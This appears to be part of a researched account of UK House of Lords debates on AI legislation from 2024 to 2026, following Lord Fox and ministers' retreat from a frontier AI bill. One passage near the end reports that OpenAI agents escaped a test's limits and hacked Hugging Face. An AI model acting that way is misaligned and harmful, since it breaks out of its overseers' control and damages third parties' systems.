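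He mostly spoke on the bill in support of other people's amendments, but he tabled amendment 82 himself to find out who in government was responsible for technical standards, the detailed specifications that let browsers, websites and apps work together. He said that in other industries he had seen Britain send technical staff to negotiate standards, while other countries used the meetings to advance their national interests and their leading companies. He argued that Google and Apple had a large part in writing the web standards that their rivals must follow. In 2022 one of the main standards bodies had passed a standard that, according to him, let the two dominant browsers favour their own payment wallets.

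He wanted the CMA to police this, and warned that much of its other work would otherwise come too late. He did not intend to press the amendment to a vote, but he wanted a full reply from the minister on how Britain would engage with the standards bodies, and asked, "If it is not the CMA, who and how?"

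## The promised frontier AI bill and Lord Fox's later questions, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and set out its planned laws in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. The King said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, but the government did not list an AI bill for the session. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had questioned Viscount Camrose from the opposition benches the previous winter, was now a science minister. On 30 July she told peers that the planned frontier AI bill would place "targeted requirements on a handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (Hansard, 2024). It would also give a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which ministers later renamed the AI Security Institute. The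 government would consult the public before introducing the bill.

The bill would have added to the sector-regulator model. Existing regulators would still deal with most uses of AI, and the new law would cover only the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It was therefore much narrower than Lord Holmes's bill and, as Baroness Jones described it, offered nothing specific to a job applicant rejected by a shortlisting tool.

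### Lord Fox on the King's Speech

Peers debated the programme over several days. Patrick Vallance, now Lord Vallance and science minister, opened the debate on 22 July. In 2023, Conservative ministers had cited his warning against rushing. Hansard's *King's Speech (4th Day)* (2024) records that he listed the day's subjects as economic growth, infrastructure and employment.

Lord Fox said he would concentrate on stability, investment, infrastructure and skills, and would "leave it to others" to discuss trade with the European Union "and some technology issues". His speech, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Fox debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024), does not mention AI.

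Lord Fox welcomed the government's aims and promised that his party would work with ministers where it could. He thought growth would depend on private investment, and asked why the country needed a national wealth fund when it already had an infrastructure bank and a business bank. On skills, he asked "who will lay the bricks" for everything the government wanted to build. He said the planned skills bill lacked urgency, and that ministers could immediately turn the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that pays for apprenticeships, into a more flexible skills levy. In 2023 he had asked about managers' skills, but this time he was mostly worried about a shortage of workers.

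Lord Clement-Jones, the party's science and technology spokesperson, spoke in the same debate, so Lord Fox was following an ordinary division of work when he left technology to others. He did not say which technology issues he meant. He welcomed a statutory council to oversee industrial policy, and was surprised that ministers would not give the National Infrastructure Commission a statutory role too. But those bodies would advise the government or oversee its projects, so his support for them is little evidence of whether he wanted legal duties on AI developers.

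That autumn he asked Lord Vallance about visas for scientists and about bureaucracy at UKRI, the main public funder of research, but neither question was about AI.

### How the bill slipped

Lord Vallance still spoke of the bill as a settled plan on 17 October 2024. Lord Holmes had asked for legislation covering the whole economy, and Labour's Baroness Chakrabarti wanted an Act "sooner rather than later". Lord Vallance told them that existing regulators could handle much of AI if they had the skills, but the most advanced models needed their own law because they cut across so many fields. Baroness Stowell feared that such a law would shut out smaller competitors. He replied that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that week that developers needed some guard-rails and certainty. "It is not right to leave nothing as these models progress," he said, according to the transcript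 on Parallel Parliament. He promised an extensive consultation over the next few months.

Earl Russell was the only Liberal Democrat to speak that day. He asked the government to support digital signatures that would let people check whether a photograph was real. Lord Vallance said the technology for marking images was on its way but not ready.

By 29 April 2025 the consultation had still not begun, and Lord Vallance said it would start later that year. Camrose, now asking questions for the Conservatives, asked about the bill's scope, timing and purpose. Lord Vallance addressed only the scope, saying the bill would cover artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most tasks, and other new cutting-edge models. Two Liberal Democrats asked about the recent AI summit in Paris, where Britain had declined to sign a declaration that 60 other countries supported.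 Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the government was going backwards. Baroness Kramer asked which words ministers had wanted to remove, and Lord Vallance offered to write to her (Hansard, 2025).

In July 2025 Lord Vallance said only that the government was preparing a consultation and would update Parliament "in due course". Lord Clement-Jones quoted the science secretary's own description of hackers and fraudsters using AI, which ended with "real, tangible harms, happening right now", and asked why ministers were not acting with more urgency. Lord Vallance agreed the matter was urgent and pointed to other legislation, such as the Online Safety Act, but said of the AI bill, "It would be very wrong to try to rush this" (Hansard, 2025).

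In the same exchange, Viscount Colville gave peers a reason to doubt voluntary commitments. He said Google had agreed at the Bletchley summit to publish a safety card with each frontier model, explaining how the company had tested it, but had released Gemini 2.5 that March without one. Lord Vallance answered by describing the AI Security Institute's work with companies around the world. That work depended on companies agreeing to take part, so his answer did not address companies that broke their commitments.

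Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in both the business and science departments, was even more guarded on 17 November, saying that the government did not speculate about legislation for future sessions and that she could not confirm the timing of any bill. Lord Clement-Jones, who was concerned with copyright, asked whether the government's new talks with peers and the creative industries would be meaningless without a bill in 2026, and whether the lack of one would show the influence of big technology companies. Baroness Lloyd replied that it would be premature to decide on legislation before the talks had finished, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

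On 22 January 2026 Labour's Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lord Leong, who in opposition had promised urgent binding regulation, answered for the government. He gave no date and described a system of existing regulators applying shared principles, much as Camrose had done. Earl Russell asked what specific mechanisms would keep people in control of increasingly autonomous systems. Lord Leong replied by mentioning the moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million of investment in British AI, but did not name a mechanism (Hansard, 2026).

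Two weeks earlier, in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones had asked whether Britain would act seriously on human control or let large technology companies override it in their own interests. By 3 February Lord Leong was saying "We will legislate where necessary", in Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). The government had moved from promising a particular bill to keeping its options open, and no minister had told peers that the policy had changed.

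Lord Fox did not speak in the exchanges on AI legislation of 30 July and 17 October 2024, 29 April, 21 July and 17 November 2025, or 22 January 2026. On 22 July 2025 another peer welcomed him back after an accident, according to an archive of UK Parliament debates, so he may have been away the day before. On 17 November he was busy with the Employment Rights Bill.

### Lord Fox's questions in September 2025

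Lord Fox asked about AI twice in the first week of September 2025. On 1 September Camrose asked how ministers were measuring the productivity gains from AI in the Civil Service. A trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had suggested that it saved officials 26 minutes a day, but Camrose pointed out that saving time was not the same as being more productive. Lord Vallance agreed. He said a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found that 95% of companies got very little benefit from AI while 5% got a great deal. He thought the successful companies had trained their staff and changed how they worked.

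Lord Fox said that, in his experience, bringing other technologies into large organisations had "a huge cultural aspect". He asked whether the minister agreed that "the entire workforce has to want it to succeed", and how the government and the Civil Service would manage the cultural change. Lord Vallance agreed that the challenge was cultural and said it needed leadership as well as training, according to Hansard's *Civil Service* (2025).

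This was close to Lord Fox's 2023 question about managers, and this time the minister, Lord Vallance, addressed the point. He did not give a plan for changing the culture, though he had told an earlier questioner about schemes to train staff and recruit people with AI skills, including in the senior ranks. Lord Fox's claim about the entire workforce went further than the MIT findings Lord Vallance had described, which concerned training and reorganisation rather than whether every employee was willing.

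Two days later Labour's Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe proposed a "sovereign open artificial intelligence service", a British system in which citizens could own shares. Lord Vallance listed what the government was already doing, including a sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million and a new supercomputer. Lord Fox noticed that the list left out the Alan Turing Institute. He said the institute should be a powerhouse of British capability but seemed to be "descending into chaos and internecine struggle", and asked what the government was doing to sort it out.

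Lord Vallance replied that the institute was independent, that a 2023 review had found it needed significant changes, and that those changes were under way. He was confident it would become better at producing useful work for defence, climate and healthcare. Earlier in the same exchange, Lord Holmes had asked when the consultation on the AI bill would appear, and Lord Vallance could confirm only that it would not be in September (Hansard, 2025). Lord Fox spoke later and did not discuss the bill. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether freely available models would be an easier way to reduce dependence on foreign companies.

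### The regulation for growth bill

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention a frontier AI bill. Ministers instead offered a regulation for growth bill, which would create powers to set up regulatory sandboxes like those in Lord Holmes's bill in any part of the economy. The government had been planning something similar for AI, called the AI growth lab, and in March Lord Holmes had asked what legislation the lab would need, according to Hansard (2026).

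The two bills had different purposes. The frontier AI bill was to put new requirements on a few developers, while sandboxes help companies bring products to market and can involve relaxing existing rules. Lord Clement-Jones said that, according to the government's briefing notes, a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. He feared a "Henry VIII power grab", meaning that ministers could change Acts of Parliament without Parliament passing new ones. The government had not yet published the text, so peers could not check how far the powers would go.

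He was speaking on 4 June, in a one-hour debate that Lord Holmes had secured on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. Hansard (2026) lists two Liberal Democrat speeches, neither by Lord Fox. Lord McNally wanted a committee of both Houses to examine a draft bill. He also wanted a standing government group, modelled on the COBRA emergency committee, to anticipate problems. Lord Clement-Jones called the frontier AI bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" and asked for a cross-sector framework.

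Several peers cited Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had shown only to selected partners because it could carry out cyberattacks. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that Anthropic had sent the model to the AI Security Institute for testing, and argued that this showed companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. He thought more rules would favour large firms that could afford compliance departments. Labour's Lord Watson of Invergowrie argued instead that a company more interested in profit might have released such a model. Lord Watson's argument was stronger, because one developer's caution is weak evidence about the others, and Viscount Colville had already described a company that missed a much easier commitment.

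The institute's position was also uncertain. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for testing. But it was still a unit inside the science department, and a future government could close it overnight. He wanted to make it an independent statutory body. Baroness Jones had promised it a statutory footing in 2024, but that promise had lapsed with the rest of the bill.

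Baroness Lloyd defended regulating AI at the point of use. Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, then asked her why ministers had changed their minds. He favoured a short law making existing regulators adopt a set of principles, much like the duty proposed in the 2023 white paper, and did not want a single AI regulator. She said AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors.

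Baroness Lloyd's answer was a reasonable reply to Lord Holmes, who wanted rules for the whole economy, but it did not explain the change of policy. Lord Vallance had said much the same about regulators in October 2024, and had concluded that the most advanced models needed separate legislation because they were general-purpose. Baroness Lloyd did not say why that conclusion was wrong.

On 16 July the minister similarly told peers that the regulation for growth bill was coming, that context-specific regulation was best and that the government would "legislate where we need to". One peer, who declared an interest in the law firm DLA Piper, as Lord Clement-Jones usually does, asked whether Britain would follow Australia towards mandatory AI standards. The minister did not commit to them. The Parallel Parliament transcript does not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether Lord Fox took part.

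### Jobs and the G7 in the summer of 2026

An archive of UK Parliament debates credits Lord Fox with three contributions from that summer relevant to AI policy or the job market it affects. Its attributions are unreliable because it also files the words of ministers and other peers under his name, and its transcripts of these three debates do not identify the speakers.

The speech most safely attributed to Lord Fox is the Liberal Democrat response on 23 June to a government statement on the G7 summit. The speaker was standing in for Lord Purvis and set out the party's policy on Europe. The speech, in Hansard's *G7 Summit* (2026), covers Ukraine, the Middle East, Sudan, migration, trade with the European Union, drones and missile defence, but not AI. In a separate exchange the same day, Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and whether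 it would now champion binding international obligations. Baroness Lloyd answered that the convention left countries free to rely on sector regulators. Parallel Parliament's transcript of that exchange does name the speakers, and Lord Fox is not among them.

On 13 July peers asked about AI and employment. The question credited to Lord Fox cited a survey in which 42% of young people thought AI threatened their job prospects. The speaker described "a crisis of confidence" and asked what ministers were doing, alongside training, to set out "a human vision" for the young. The minister pointed to a youth guarantee, support for employers who hire young people, and changes to the growth and skills levy. Some of these measures could help school-leavers find work, but they did not provide the broader vision the speaker had asked for.

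That question may not be Lord Fox's. It refers to Baroness Lane-Fox, whose surname an automatic index could have mistaken for his, and nothing else in the question identifies the speaker. Earlier in the exchange, another peer had asked the government to make employers test recruitment software for bias before using it widely, which would be a specific form of statutory regulation. The minister pointed to existing guidance and said a new unit would consider whether it needed updating, according to Hansard's *Employment* (2026).

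The next day's question, in Hansard's *Business Hiring* (2026), fits Lord Fox's brief better. The speaker said that entry-level recruitment was at a 13-year low and that graduates with excellent degrees were receiving hundreds of rejections, and asked whether the minister accepted that this was a market failure. The speaker did not mention AI, but the minister replied that AI recruiting was affecting graduates and that the government had issued guidance to employers. Lord Fox may have asked both July questions, but neither called for a law on AI.

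### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. Narayan's post now spanned the Cabinet Office and a department that combined business and trade with science and innovation. The department that Lord Fox's business brief covers was therefore partly responsible for AI.

Pressure for legislation grew in September. On the 4th, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering "additional statutory requirements". The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members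 from both Houses, called for legislation the same month. It had questioned Narayan in February, in its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

On 30 November, Burnham said he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that he had indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

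There is a practical case for that order. Camrose had pointed out in October 2024 that developers can move their work away from countries whose rules they dislike, and common rules would make that less attractive. But international agreements are slow, and other governments can delay them. In December 2026 Britain still had no frontier AI bill and no date for one. The archive's list of Lord Fox's contributions ends on 14 July, so it does not show whether he responded to the committee or to Burnham.
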